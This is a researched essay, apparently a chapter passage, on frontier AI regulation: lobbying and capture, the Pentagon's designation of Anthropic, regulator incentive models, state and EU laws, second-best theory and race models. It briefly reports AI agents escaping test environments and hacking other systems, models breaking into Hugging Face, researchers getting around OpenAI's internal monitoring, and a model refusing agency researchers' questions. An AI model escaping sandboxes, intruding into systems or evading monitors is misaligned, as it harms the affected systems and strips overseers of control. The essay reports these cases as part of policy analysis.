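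The interviewer showed people a table of possible channels before asking which ones mattered, and this probably made each channel easier to name. The counts also show how many experts thought a channel was in use, not whether it changed a law. Wei and colleagues found little agreement on the public interest either. Interviewees proposed 14 goals for regulation, and preventing harm was the only one that came up in more than seven interviews. Two people can therefore disagree about whether the same law is captured, which makes the accusation easy to make. When Anthropic's Dario Amodei proposed binding rules for frontier developers in November 2026, David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan regulatory capture. Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) are more pessimistic than most of the interviewees were. *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* describes AI companies' influence as a growing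 threat to the rule of law.

Companies have spent more on lobbying since the interviews. Washington lobbyists received almost $130 million for AI-related work in 2025, a record, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Companies Spend Record Amount on Lobbying* (2026). Fortune reported that Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia, Anthropic and OpenAI employed 307 lobbyists in the first quarter of 2026, about one for every two members of Congress. *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (Gold, 2026) reports that Meta spent $5.9 million in the third quarter, the most of any large technology company. Nvidia reported $2.15 million, Anthropic $2.11 million and OpenAI $1.53 million, according to Infobae's *OpenAI, Anthropic y Nvidia gastaron USD 7,5 millones en lobby en Washington* (2026). It was a record quarter for all three. Campaign spending can be larger. Meta set aside $65 million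 to elect state officials friendly to AI in 2026, according to New York Times reporting cited in *Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying*. That is about eleven times what Meta spent on federal lobbying in the third quarter.

It is harder to establish what the companies wanted for this money. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the nonprofit Alliance for Secure AI Action, has said that all of it is on the side of no regulation and no accountability, according to Infobae. That seems too simple. Anthropic's lobbyists worked on AI safety standards and export controls, among other things, according to Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026). OpenAI's discussed oversight frameworks and antitrust protection for competitors that share information. But federal disclosure forms list the subjects a company lobbied on, not the position it took, so a company that lobbied on a safety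 standard could have been trying to strengthen it or weaken it.

On 29 September 2026, executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Nvidia, xAI, Google and Meta agreed at the White House to regulate themselves through internal controls, board oversight and outside audits. President Trump called the agreement morally binding. One of Wei and colleagues' interviewees had named reliance on self-regulation alone as a possible result of regulatory capture. Around the same time, though, the Federal Trade Commission, which protects American consumers, was demanding information from Anthropic and OpenAI about safety incidents.

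Lobbying does not explain all lenient policy. A government that wants its own companies to win may give them much of what they would otherwise have to lobby for. *Regulating AI Development* (Koonin, 2026) recounts that Trump had withdrawn a more ambitious draft of an executive order on AI earlier in the year, saying that he did not want to get in the way of American leadership.

### A government using its power for other ends

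Anthropic lost a contract and was declared a supply chain risk after it refused to let the Pentagon use its model without restriction. The defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, whose title is now Secretary of War, made the declaration in March 2026 under two separate laws. It let the department forbid its contractors to use Anthropic's products. In *Radical Optionality* (April 2026), Winter and Bullock, both of the Institute for Law & AI, wrote that the government appeared to be abusing powers meant for foreign adversaries and wartime emergencies to punish a domestic company for a lawful position in a contract negotiation.

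The courts have split over the two designations of Anthropic. In August a federal judge in California found one to be "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one. The law in the California case concerns an "adversary" who might compromise a system, while the law in the Washington case concerns "any person", according to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA*, so the appeals court did not need to find that Anthropic meant any harm.

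The government's evidence was that Anthropic's model, Claude, had refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency and that the company had said a possible military operation would breach its terms of use. The department feared that people could die if the model refused to cooperate during a real operation. According to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), the majority found this fear reasonable and resolved doubts about the law in the government's favour because national security was involved. It also concluded that the department had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term, not because of its public advocacy on AI safety. The department had skipped procedures the law requires before a designation, but the court treated this as a harmless error. Anthropic has challenged the ruling, according to Herbert Smith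 Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026).

The department used a security power to punish criticism, in the California judge's view, or wanted a dependable supplier, a legitimate aim for an army, in the appeals court's. Advisers on AI safety had neither purpose in mind when they asked governments to take more power over developers. The department's pressure also targeted limits that the company had set on the use of its own model. According to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation*, the appeals court's ruling may turn the law into a tool against domestic suppliers whose restrictions conflict with the government's operational needs.

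An adviser who recommends licensing should ask whether a government could withhold the licence until a developer dropped a safeguard. Keeping the licensing agency separate from the ministries that buy AI would help, although a president or prime minister may control both. Winter and Bullock left wider emergency powers out of their recommendations because of this risk, but they concede that a government might need to exclude a company or force changes to a model in a real emergency.

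### A model in which regulators may not do their job

Balabanova, Bashir and colleagues (2025), in *Media and responsible AI governance*, examined mathematically what might keep a regulator honest. Their model is an evolutionary game, in which members of a group copy whichever of their peers are doing better, so that profitable behaviour spreads. It has four groups:

- Users either follow commentators' advice about adopting an AI system or never adopt it.
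- Developers build safe AI at an extra cost or unsafe AI without it.
- Regulators pay to check developers or skip the checks. In both cases they benefit when people adopt AI, for instance through taxes on sales.
- Commentators, meaning journalists and other opinion leaders, pay to investigate or simply guess. Their reputation rises when they are right and falls when they are wrong.

The outcome depends on whom the commentators investigate. If they investigate developers, users find out directly which AI is safe, and developers build safely to keep their customers. Regulators get the same benefit from adoption whether or not they check, and checking reduces their payoff. They therefore stop checking, but in this version safe AI does not depend on them.

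If commentators investigate the regulators, users refuse AI that a lax regulator oversees, and the lax regulator loses *b_R*. Everybody doing their job is then a stable outcome under three conditions:

*b_R > c_R*, *u > c_P*, and *p_w(b_I + c_w) > c_I*

The first condition is that the regulator gains more from adoption than checking costs it. The second is that the penalty for an unsafe developer, *u*, exceeds the extra cost of building safely, *c_P*. The third is that investigating costs a commentator less, *c_I*, than the commentator loses on average by guessing. That loss depends on the chance that a guess is wrong, *p_w*, the reputation gained by being right, *b_I*, and the reputation lost by being wrong, *c_w*. Balabanova and colleagues mostly set *p_w* at 0.5 and *c_w* at 1. An investigation that costs 0.5 is then worthwhile for any positive *b_I*, but one that costs 5 is worthwhile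 only if *b_I* is above 9. When investigating costs too much, commentators guess, and nobody has much reason to be careful.

Advice to set up a regulator therefore also assumes that somebody is watching the regulator and that the public will react to the findings. In the model, users react by refusing the product. Real customers rarely know which agency examined an AI system, and an agency's budget seldom depends on sales. Refusal also protects only the people who might have used the product. If thieves steal an AI system's weights and use them to attack a hospital, the patients cannot protect themselves by refusing to use the system.

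Balabanova and colleagues also had two language models, GPT-4o and Mistral Large, play a single round in the four roles. The models playing regulators mostly skipped the checks, even in the version with journalists watching them, where the mathematical model had predicted more cooperation. This is weak evidence about how officials behave, because a player only had to compare two numbers. In the sample prompt, when everyone else cooperates, a regulator scores −1 for checking and 4 for not checking.

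### What the agencies can do

A well-meaning agency still needs money, staff, access to the models and legal power. The best-known bodies differ widely in how much of these they have. Britain's AI Security Institute gets roughly ten times as much funding as its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), according to Winter and Bullock, who think even the British sum is far too small. Under two prime ministers, the institute has had a performance target for hiring researchers from frontier developers. It tests frontier models before release, shares results with CAISI and sometimes tests models jointly with it. But when Britain founded the institute, it did not give it the power to make developers hand over their models.

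CAISI is short of legal power as well as money. The executive order that Trump signed in June 2026 set up a voluntary arrangement for developers to share models with federal evaluators. Koonin reports that the order cannot be read as authorising mandatory licences or clearance before release. Advising an American federal agency to license frontier models therefore assumes a power that the agency does not have. Congress would have to grant that power, and in 2023 it passed only 27 bills that became law.

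The European AI Office, which oversees general-purpose models under the EU's AI Act, has the strongest legal powers of the three, but most frontier developers are American, which limits what it can learn. It also struggles to hire. Developers can pay many times a government salary, and EU recruitment is slow and under political pressure to balance the nationalities of staff, according to Winter and Bullock.

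A regulator's access to developers' systems may matter more than the size of its staff. Two researchers found ways around OpenAI's internal monitoring in 2026 because the company agreed to give them access. A much larger office that read only published frameworks would probably have found none of these workarounds. But an agency that needs a developer's permission cannot count on getting it from one with something to hide.

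### What current laws demand of the regulator

Laws on frontier AI differ a great deal in how much they rely on the authority that enforces them.

| Law | What developers have to do | What the authority has to be able to do |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Publish a safety framework, report critical incidents within 15 days, and not punish certain whistleblowers | Receive reports, and notice when a company departs from its framework |
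| New York's RAISE Act, from 1 January 2027 | With revenue above $500 million, publish a framework and report critical incidents within 72 hours | The same, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation |
| Illinois's SB 315, from the start of 2027 | Meet similar duties and, from 2028, undergo an independent audit every year | Tell a good audit from a poor one |
| EU AI Act, with enforcement powers since 2 August 2026 | Document risks and safeguards in detail; the EU's code of practice sets out how | Evaluate models itself, restrict their sale and fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

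Winter and Bullock point out that the California and New York laws mostly make a legal duty of what developers were already doing voluntarily. They think this is sensible because states generally lack the capacity to handle detailed confidential reports. But the duty is only as demanding as the developer's framework, and the frameworks that Stelling and colleagues scored in 2025 were mostly weak. The fines are small for companies of this size. A first violation in New York could cost Anthropic less than half of what it spent on federal lobbying in one quarter of 2026.

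Whistleblowers could make up for some of the missing capacity, since an employee can tell an agency things that its own staff would be unlikely to find. SB 53 protects employees whose job is to assess or manage catastrophic risks, so an engineer on another team who discovers a problem may have less protection. A bipartisan bill in the US Senate would cover anyone who reports a substantial and specific danger to the public, even if the company has broken no law.

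Illinois leaves much of the checking to auditors. Its law was the first in any American state to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, as the law firm Morrison Foerster noted in July 2026. The state therefore does not have to employ many specialists, but the assumption of public spirit now applies to the auditors. Experiments in other industries have tested what happens when the audited company chooses and pays its auditor.

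The EU's law demands the most of its regulator and allows it to impose the largest fines. A developer with a turnover of €10 billion could be fined €300 million. The regulator may still find these powers difficult to use. Bloomberg reported on 4 December 2026 that the European Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as early as that month, after both had disclosed that AI agents got out of test environments and hacked other systems. Some lawyers argue that the law's exemption for research covers such testing. If they are right, the Commission would have willing staff and large fines available but no legal power over the conduct in question.

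Definitions can also leave a regulator without power over the models that matter. California's SB 1047, vetoed in 2024, would have covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. A few months later, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a leading model whose final training run apparently cost less than $6 million. New York's revenue threshold will probably stay useful longer than a training-cost threshold, though it misses a small company that builds something dangerous cheaply. Winter and Bullock would let an agency set and update the definition, because a legislature would have to pass a new bill to change it. But this requires more trust in the agency's motives, since a captured agency could change the definition to suit the industry.

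### Would governments sustain restraint?

Even an honest and competent regulator needs a government that keeps supporting it when its decisions become expensive. Koonin, a physicist at Stanford's Hoover Institution and a former under secretary at the US Department of Energy, doubts that any government would do so for long if the regulator limited the development of more capable models. He does not object to rules on how people use AI in hiring, lending or medicine.

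Koonin begins with verification. Inspectors can monitor nuclear programmes because enrichment plants are large and uranium is hard to obtain, whereas a data centre that trains a dangerous model looks from outside like one that forecasts the weather. Koonin also argues that national self-interest works against restraint, because countries tend to abandon agreements when compliance stops being easy, as they did with successive climate agreements, and because AI brings military advantage. Finally, restraint on AI would require countries to give up better cancer diagnosis, larger harvests and higher productivity, whereas restraint on nuclear weapons required most of them to give up only a weapon. The doctors, farmers and software developers who want AI's benefits are too numerous and too vocal for any government to resist indefinitely. Koonin concludes that the political economy of restraint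 is "probably unsustainable".

The part about benefits is weaker than it looks. Doctors and farmers gain from using AI, but most of them could keep using existing models while a developer delayed the next one. They are also a dispersed group, so by Stigler's reasoning they would lobby weakly. If a pause collapsed, pressure from the few companies whose revenue depended on the next model seems a likelier cause than pressure from doctors. That would call for a different remedy, such as limits on lobbying or separate funding for the agency.

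Koonin's argument about verification is also too sweeping for frontier models. Koonin writes that a bedroom could serve as a laboratory, which may be true of smaller models. Satellites can identify major data centres, as the Centre for Future Generations' *The closing window for AI governance* notes, although they cannot reveal what kind of model is inside. Inspectors would at least know which buildings to visit. Koonin's argument is strongest on self-interest, which may lead a government to refuse foreign inspectors.

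Winter and Bullock propose a way to avoid much of this problem. They want governments to hold off on heavy regulation for now and spend freely on being able to regulate well later. Governments would require developers to report test results confidentially, and would protect whistleblowers, recruit experts, test models and strengthen security at the companies. These measures cost developers little. The Biden administration's proposed reporting rule, which lapsed after Trump revoked the order behind it, would have amounted to about five companies each sending one email every few months. Taxpayers would bear most of the cost, and Winter and Bullock consider almost any sum justified if AI might change the world as much as the industrial revolution did. They also argue that governments should start now, because recruiting experts, arranging secure testing and drafting workable powers take years.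 The AI Act took more than three years to pass.

Koonin would accept much of this. He recommends that developers keep detailed records of their models' abilities, tests and incidents for a government body to inspect in confidence, and that public money fund research into how models work. He warns that such requirements can become paperwork done for show. The two essays differ mainly over what happens when inspectors find something alarming. Better information helps only if a government acts on it, and it would have to do so when the costs Koonin describes become visible and the companies have the most to lose.

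Low cost does not guarantee funding either. Almost nobody in Washington publicly opposes more government testing of models, and both OpenAI and Anthropic have suggested expanding it. Yet Winter and Bullock report that a Senate bill to create a federal testing regime had no serious chance of passing. The public choice explanation would be that everyone would benefit a little from a better-funded CAISI, but hardly anybody would benefit enough to fight for it.

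One of their suggestions, a conditional rule, could reduce the difficulty. Such a rule takes effect only when a stated event occurs, such as a model passing a test for a dangerous ability. Legislators would vote on it while it burdens nobody, which is when Koonin expects governments to be willing. Once the event occurred, companies that disliked the rule would need Congress to pass a new bill to repeal it, and the difficulty of passing bills would help keep the rule in place.

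## When does following only part of good advice make things worse?

The laws on frontier AI bind only some developers, and companies can abandon voluntary promises, so some developers will usually follow safety advice while others ignore it. Economists showed in the 1950s that partial compliance can fail to bring even part of the benefit. If five companies adopting a safeguard would do a lot of good, one company adopting it alone may do no good, or even cause harm.

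### The theory of the second best

Richard Lipsey and Kelvin Lancaster published the general theory of second best in 1956. If the best outcome requires several conditions and one of them cannot be met, meeting the others may not improve the outcome. The best remaining option, which economists call the second best, may violate all the other conditions.

Lipsey (2007), in *Reflections on the general theory of second best at its golden jubilee*, restates the original article's example of a small country that makes one product and imports two others. Suppose that it bakes bread and imports tea, and that the government cannot remove its tariff on tea. The tariff makes people buy too little tea and too much bread. The government now has to choose a tariff for the other import. If tea traded freely, the best tariff would be zero. With the tea tariff in place, the answer depends on what the other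 import is:

- If it is butter, which people eat with bread, the tariff should be higher than the one on tea, because cheap butter would encourage people to buy even more bread.
- If it is lemons, which people put in tea, the government should subsidise them.
- If people buy it in place of both bread and tea, the best tariff is above zero but below the one on tea.

Free trade in butter is good advice for a country that follows it for everything, and bad advice for this one.

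The result depends on the goods affecting one another. Lipsey accepts that when two parts of an economy do not interact, fixing one cannot disrupt the other, but he knows of few if any real cases. There may be more of them in AI safety. A developer that encrypts its model weights without slowing its research does not affect the race, so it can take that advice whatever its rivals do. A pause does affect who is ahead, and the safeguards to worry about are those that, like a pause, slow a developer down.

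Lipsey also replies to a critic who objected that the theory assumes a benevolent policymaker. He points out that the proof concerns only a policy's effects, regardless of who adopts it or why. A developer with excellent motives can therefore do harm by following good advice alone.

Economists disagree about how much practical use the theory of second best has. Yew-Kwang Ng argued that meeting the ideal conditions one at a time is still the best policy under fairly general circumstances. Lipsey (2012), in *A Critique of Ng's Third-Best Theory*, disputes this because the effect of any one change depends on its context. *Welfare Economics and Second-Best Theory*, an essay in the *Cato Journal*, argues that the theory works in blackboard demonstrations but cannot help with public issues. Lipsey partly agrees, since nobody knows enough about a real economy to calculate its second best. He recommends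 improvements fitted to particular situations, based on evidence and a good deal of judgement. For an adviser, the theory mainly removes the presumption that a lone pause helps just because a pause by everyone would. It gives no reason to think that a lone pause is harmful.

*The General Theory of Second Best Is More General Than You Think* argues that the theory of second best bears on which abstract principles to adopt as well as on how to carry them out. Rawls similarly warned that principles chosen for a just society might not hold in an unjust one.

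### A careful developer and a careless rival

Suppose that two developers are racing, that one of them will end up in the lead, and that only the leader's model can cause a catastrophe. The careful developer leads with probability *p* if it races and *q* if it pauses to improve its safeguards. If it leads, the risk of catastrophe is *a* after racing and *b* after pausing. If the rival leads, the risk is *r*. The total risk is then

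*pa + (1 − p)r* if the careful developer races, and

*qb + (1 − q)r* if it pauses alone.

Pausing alone lowers the total risk only if

*q(r − b) > p(r − a)*.

Each side multiplies the chance that the careful developer leads by how much safer the world is when it does. Pausing makes its lead safer and also less likely, and the inequality shows which effect is larger. Two sets of numbers give opposite answers:

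| | Pausing alone backfires | Pausing alone helps |
|---|---|---|
| Risk if the rival leads (*r*) | 30% | 30% |
| Risk if the careful developer races and leads (*a*) | 5% | 25% |
| Risk if it pauses and leads (*b*) | 2% | 5% |
| Chance that it leads if it races (*p*) | 50% | 50% |
| Chance that it leads if it pauses (*q*) | 10% | 40% |
| **Total risk if it races** | **17.5%** | **27.5%** |
| **Total risk if it pauses** | **27.2%** | **20%** |

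In the left-hand column, the developer is already much safer than its rival, so it protects the world mostly by leading. Pausing cuts its own risk by three percentage points but gives up most of its chance of leading. If both developers paused and used the same safeguards, the risk would be only 2%, whoever led.

In the right-hand column, the developer is almost as dangerous as its rival when it races, so it gives up little protection by falling behind. Even if its chance of leading dropped to 10%, as in the other column, the total risk would be no higher than if it had raced. The decision to race therefore depends heavily on the developer's estimate of its own risk when racing. A company that puts this risk at 5% will conclude that it has a duty to race, and one that puts it at 25% will conclude that it should stop.

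The result also depends on the estimate of the rival's risk. With the other left-hand figures unchanged, pausing alone would help only if that risk were below 5.75%, which is only slightly above the careful developer's own. The example also assumes that the rival does not react to the pause. If the pause had a better than 39% chance of leading the rival to adopt the same safeguards, pausing would be safer on average.

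Nobody can measure any of these numbers directly, and a developer has a financial interest in the estimates. It earns more by racing, and the case for racing is strongest when it thinks well of its own safeguards and badly of its rival's, as companies tend to do anyway. The developer also knows little about a rival's internal safeguards and may not know enough about its own. OpenAI, for example, learned a week late that its models had broken into Hugging Face. Developers, including Anthropic, have nevertheless used reasoning of this form in their own policies.

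Things get worse if both companies use the formula. Each may put its own risk at 5% and the other's at 30%, correctly calculate from those figures that it should race, and do so, though at most one of them can be right about the figures. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), which models the race between the United States and China, includes a "Saviour's Trap" in which players hold different beliefs about how safe the AI will be. A player's belief that it would finish more safely can give it an extra reason to finish first.

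Others besides developers have an interest in the estimates. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two states that each choose between racing towards superintelligence and pausing. If both expect losing control to be harmful enough, both pause out of self-interest. If both expect little harm, they race. Between these extremes, under some conditions each would pause if it trusted the other to, and under others the leader pauses while the state behind races to overtake it. Roussel and colleagues argue from expert statements and opinion polls that the perceived harm is rising. Two of the seven researchers work with the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a prohibition on superintelligence, so their estimates deserve the same scrutiny as a developer's.

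### The race to the precipice

The example with two developers treats each side's risk as given, but in the best-known model of an AI race, each team chooses its own. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) describes *n* teams competing to build the first transformative AI. Each team has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and *μ*, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (every precaution). Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest *c − s* wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

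A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between teams. When *e* is 0, a team does not mind who wins. When *e* is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. A high *μ* means skill matters more than cutting corners.

Armstrong and colleagues look for the Nash equilibrium, the set of choices from which no team would gain by changing its own choice alone. The calculation is simplest when no team knows anybody's capability, including its own. Suppose that all teams have chosen *s* and that one cuts its safety by a tiny amount *ε*:

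1. Its chance of winning rises by *ε/μ*. Winning in place of a rival is worth *se* to it, so it gains *εse/μ*.
2. It had a 1/*n* chance of winning anyway, and in that case a disaster is now more likely by *ε*. This costs it *ε/n*.
3. Teams stop cutting when the gain equals the cost, which happens at *s = μ/(en)*. If this comes to more than 1, they take every precaution.

When two teams are bitter enemies (*e* = 1) and *μ* = 1, each chooses *s* = 0.5, and the chance of disaster is 50%. Each wins half the time, as it would if both had taken every precaution, so neither gains from the extra risk. This is a collective action problem because both teams would be better off if both were more careful, but either would be worse off being more careful alone.

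Armstrong and colleagues also work out what happens when each team knows its own capability, and when every team knows everyone's. A team that knows only its own strength takes more risk the weaker it is. When all strengths are public, the strongest team takes just enough risk to stop the second team from trying to overtake it, so its safety depends on the size of its lead. Their formulas give these chances of disaster for *μ* = 1:

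| | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, *e* = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Five teams, *e* = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| Two teams, *e* = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Five teams, *e* = 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

More teams and more enmity both make a disaster more likely, so Armstrong and colleagues suggest building trust between teams and encouraging them to merge. They were more surprised that information about the teams' positions adds to the danger. A team that does not know its position has to choose a middling level of safety, while one that knows it is weak, or that a rival is close behind, has a reason to take more risk.

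Public knowledge can, however, be safer than private knowledge when enmity is low, as the table shows. Extra teams can also reduce the danger when skill matters a lot and each team knows only its own. With *e* = 0.5 and *μ* = 4, going from two teams to five lowers the chance of disaster from 4.7% to 4.0%, because the strongest of five teams is unlikely to be weak enough to take risks.

Suppose that, in the same set-up with two bitter enemies and no information, one team follows good advice alone and takes every precaution while the other stays at *s* = 0.5. The careful team now wins only one time in eight. The chance of disaster falls slightly, from 50% to 44%, because the rival, who now usually wins, is no more reckless than the careful team had been. But the careful team's own chance of building a successful AI halves, from 25% to 12.5%, so a self-interested team would not take the extra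 precautions.

A commitment that the rival can see and believe would work much better. Against a team that is sure to take every precaution, the rival needs to gamble less, and its best level of precaution rises to about *s* = 0.82. The chance of disaster falls to about 12%, and the careful team succeeds one time in three, more often than it did by racing. But once the rival is taking more precautions, the careful team would gain by secretly cutting its own. A rival that suspects this has no reason to be more careful, so a unilateral commitment may be much more effective if outsiders can check it.

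### How rivals respond to restraint

Rivals also respond to restraint in several models from 2026, and in most of them one developer's restraint does some good but much less than a rule for everyone. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) models three companies that share the danger of a catastrophe and compete for a commercial prize. The starting figures come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, in which an unrestrained race carries a 75% chance of catastrophe, so the results illustrate a mechanism and are not forecasts. If one company cuts its research to almost nothing, the other two reduce theirs from 50% of their computing power to 35%, and the chance of catastrophe falls to 57%. A rule holding all three to the same low level would cut it to 6%.

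Gan also considers companies that all follow the same half of the advice. The audits that developers promised at the White House in September 2026 come with no limit on speed. Suppose they led every company to raise safety research from 5% to 25% of its computing power. In the model, companies then race harder because racing has become less dangerous, and move 75% of their computing power into capability research. The chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 54%. If the companies also shared a speed limit, it would be 4%. Auditing alone still helps here, but the companies' reaction cancels some of the benefit.

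Whether a rival slows down may also depend on how dangerous it thinks the race is. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, study two profit-seeking firms that can speed up or slow down at any moment, while the level of capability that is safe rises at a steady rate *g*. (Full speed is 1.) A firm's profit grows at rate *α* with its own capability and shrinks at rate *β* with its rival's. Risk begins when the leader passes the safe level. With *h* for the effective rate of disaster when both firms race, the results are:

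- If *h* is below (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*), racing is an equilibrium and lasting joint restraint is not.
- If *h* is between (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*) and (1 − *g*)*α*, both racing and restraint are equilibria.
- If *h* is above (1 − *g*)*α*, restraint is an equilibrium and racing is not.

In one of their examples, *α* = 2, *β* = 1 and *g* = 0.5, so the boundaries are 0.5 and 1, and *h* is 0.9. A firm with a small lead slows down to the safe rate. If its rival is following a strategy of restraint, the rival catches up and then slows down too, and both are safe from then on. If the rival always races, the leader gets only a short safe interval, loses its lead, and earns slightly less than it would have by racing. The same pause can thus end the race or accomplish almost nothing, depending on the rival's strategy, so in this middle range an adviser needs to know what the developers expect of one another.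 The firms count a disaster only as lost profit, so a firm that cared about other people would hold back at lower levels of risk.

There is a little evidence from human behaviour. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) reports an experiment in which 338 people played a race in pairs. In each round, a player chose safe development, which moved them one step, or unsafe development, which moved them one and a half steps and paid more. Each unsafe choice raised the player's risk of a setback if they won or tied, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%. Raising the maximum from 60% to 90% made no significant difference to how often players chose unsafe development. They were much more likely to choose it after their opponent had done so. Falling behind also seemed to encourage it, though the statistical support was weaker.

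Fernández Domingos and Han looked for these patterns only after their preregistered hypotheses failed, so the result needs to be replicated. The risk in the game also fell only on the player who took it, whereas an AI catastrophe would hit careful companies too. Still, if developers behave like these players, a careful developer's restraint could make its rival more careful, which would undermine the two-developer example's assumption that *r* is fixed. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) similarly argues that racing is not always a state's best choice, partly because racing makes the other side more likely to race.

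The newer models also qualify the warning about information. In Armstrong's model, teams choose their safety level once, so they can use information only to decide how much risk to take. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, two firms keep watching each other, and each can respond if the other breaks away. If new AI models stay secret before release, a firm can build a larger lead before its rival notices, and restraint becomes harder to sustain. In Gan's model of three companies, publishing every research finding immediately removes the race, because nobody can get ahead. Gan notes that real publication comes late, leaves some research private and also reaches foreign rivals. Advice to "be transparent" could therefore help or harm, depending on whether rivals can act on what they learn and whether they learn how strong a competitor is or how to match it.

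### Timing and form

Some ways for a developer to hold back are worse than racing. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, considers a leading country and a rival that is six months behind, copies much of the leader's progress, and races throughout. The table gives the chance of a catastrophe anywhere in the world under several policies for the leader. The first column assumes that the danger ends everywhere when one country finishes developing AI as capable as the best human experts. The second assumes that each country's project remains dangerous until that project finishes.

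| What the leader does | Danger ends when one country finishes | Danger continues until both finish |
|---|---|---|
| Races | 80% | 99% |
| Slows down whenever monthly risk reaches a ceiling | 97% | 99% |
| Uses older AI models for its research | 87% | 97% |
| Pauses for 12 months, with computing power going to customers | 71% | 96% |
| Pauses for 12 months, with computing power going to safety research | 29% | 94% |

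The risk ceiling lowers the risk from the leader's own project, considered alone, from 75% to 65%. But it slows the leader mostly towards the end, when the models are most dangerous, and the rival then catches up, with equally capable models and weaker safeguards. The 12-month pause uses up the lead at the beginning instead. A rival that depends on copying slows down as it gets closer, because there is less left to copy, so it needs 12 months to close its six-month gap.

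A late pause can increase risk even when a lab has no rival. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) models a lab whose computing power keeps growing during a pause, so afterwards it moves through the later, more dangerous stages faster and spends less time exposed at each one. But its existing AI model stays in use, and remains dangerous, throughout the pause. A 12-month pause at the start lowers the total risk because that early model is not very dangerous. A pause that starts after about month 13 raises it. The result assumes that the danger of moving fast grows only in proportion to speed. If it grows more steeply, even an early pause could add risk because of the faster development that follows.

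The difference between the two columns of Gan's table also matters for the two-developer example. That example assumed that only the leader's model counts, which is much like assuming that the danger ends when the leader finishes. Gan suggests that the winner might protect everyone by some defensive intervention, but this is an assumption of the model. If a careless developer can still cause a catastrophe after a careful one has won, winning protects the world much less, and the argument that a careful developer must stay ahead is much weaker. A developer that uses this argument should therefore explain how it would use its lead to stop the others.

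### Comparing the real with the ideal

These models compare options that a developer could actually take. Arguments about regulation often compare a real arrangement with an imaginary one. The economist Harold Demsetz named this the nirvana approach in 1969, and it is now usually called the nirvana fallacy. He was criticising Kenneth Arrow, who had argued that private companies invest too little in research compared with an ideal, and that a government or another body not run for profit should therefore pay for it. Demsetz replied that a fault in private research does not show that a government would do better, because showing that requires examining the government too.

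Zhang (2025), in *Nirvana AI Governance*, applies Demsetz's three versions of the fallacy to proposals for regulating AI:

- **"The grass is always greener on the other side."** People point to the profit motive of AI companies and conclude that governments should license or audit them, without asking whether officials have the expertise, the information and the speed to do it better.
- **"Free lunch."** People propose a rule without counting its costs. Zhang's example is a Chinese regulation of 2023 whose long list of forbidden outputs amounts, in Zhang's view, to a zero-risk standard, and leads chatbots to refuse useful requests.
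- **"The people could be different."** People judge AI against a world in which nobody makes mistakes. Rules that demand a full explanation of every AI decision, for example, ask more than anyone asks of human decision-makers, who can't fully explain their own.

Zhang's complaint about licensing is fair, given that existing agencies are short of money, staff or legal power. But Zhang also claims that AI companies under enough market pressure will make their systems less risky "automatically, voluntarily, and continuously". This compares a real government, with its faults, to an ideal market. Zhang does say that self-regulation works best when users can see the improvement and the public wants it. Those conditions hold for a chatbot that gives wrong answers, because its users notice and may leave, but not for risks such as stolen model weights, which mostly harm people who aren't the developer's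 customers.

People can make each of the three mistakes as easily when arguing against regulation as when arguing for it. Failures by a company or a regulator don't prove that the other would do better. An unregulated market isn't a free lunch either, since people are harmed by accidents that a rule would have prevented. Lipsey argues that the theorems proving markets efficient can't settle practical questions because they rest on unrealistic assumptions, such as perfect competition. In Lipsey's view, the better defence of markets is that they coordinate economic activity better than any known alternative, though not optimally. A defender of self-regulation could make a similar argument about AI safety, but would need evidence about how well companies control their risks without regulation.

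Zhang recommends judging AI against the real world, where risks are everywhere and people live well with them. This works for bias or misinformation, because both existed long before AI and people can compare them with and without it. It is less useful for a catastrophe that has never happened, because no society has lived with a 17.5% risk of one.

People can make the same mistakes with the two-developer example. Someone who argues for pausing alone by citing the 2% risk that both developers could achieve together is comparing racing with an outcome that one developer can't bring about. Someone who argues for racing may also be relying on an ideal assumption, that the careful developer stays just as careful while it hurries. In the left-hand column, racing adds only three percentage points to its risk. Racing may add much more for a company that is short of time, watching a rival and testing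 a new model every few weeks. If the company's own risk when racing exceeds about 24%, pausing alone is safer even with a 10% chance of leading.

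## How do AI developers' safety policies allow for less careful rivals?

In the two-developer example, a careful company could do harm by pausing while a careless one raced on. The leading developers' safety policies reflect this worry. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each allow themselves to apply weaker safeguards than they think everyone should, if rivals do not apply comparable ones. Such a clause turns a unilateral commitment, which holds whatever others do, into a conditional one, which holds only if others act in a stated way. Anthropic has published the fullest account of its reasons.

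### Anthropic's promise to pause

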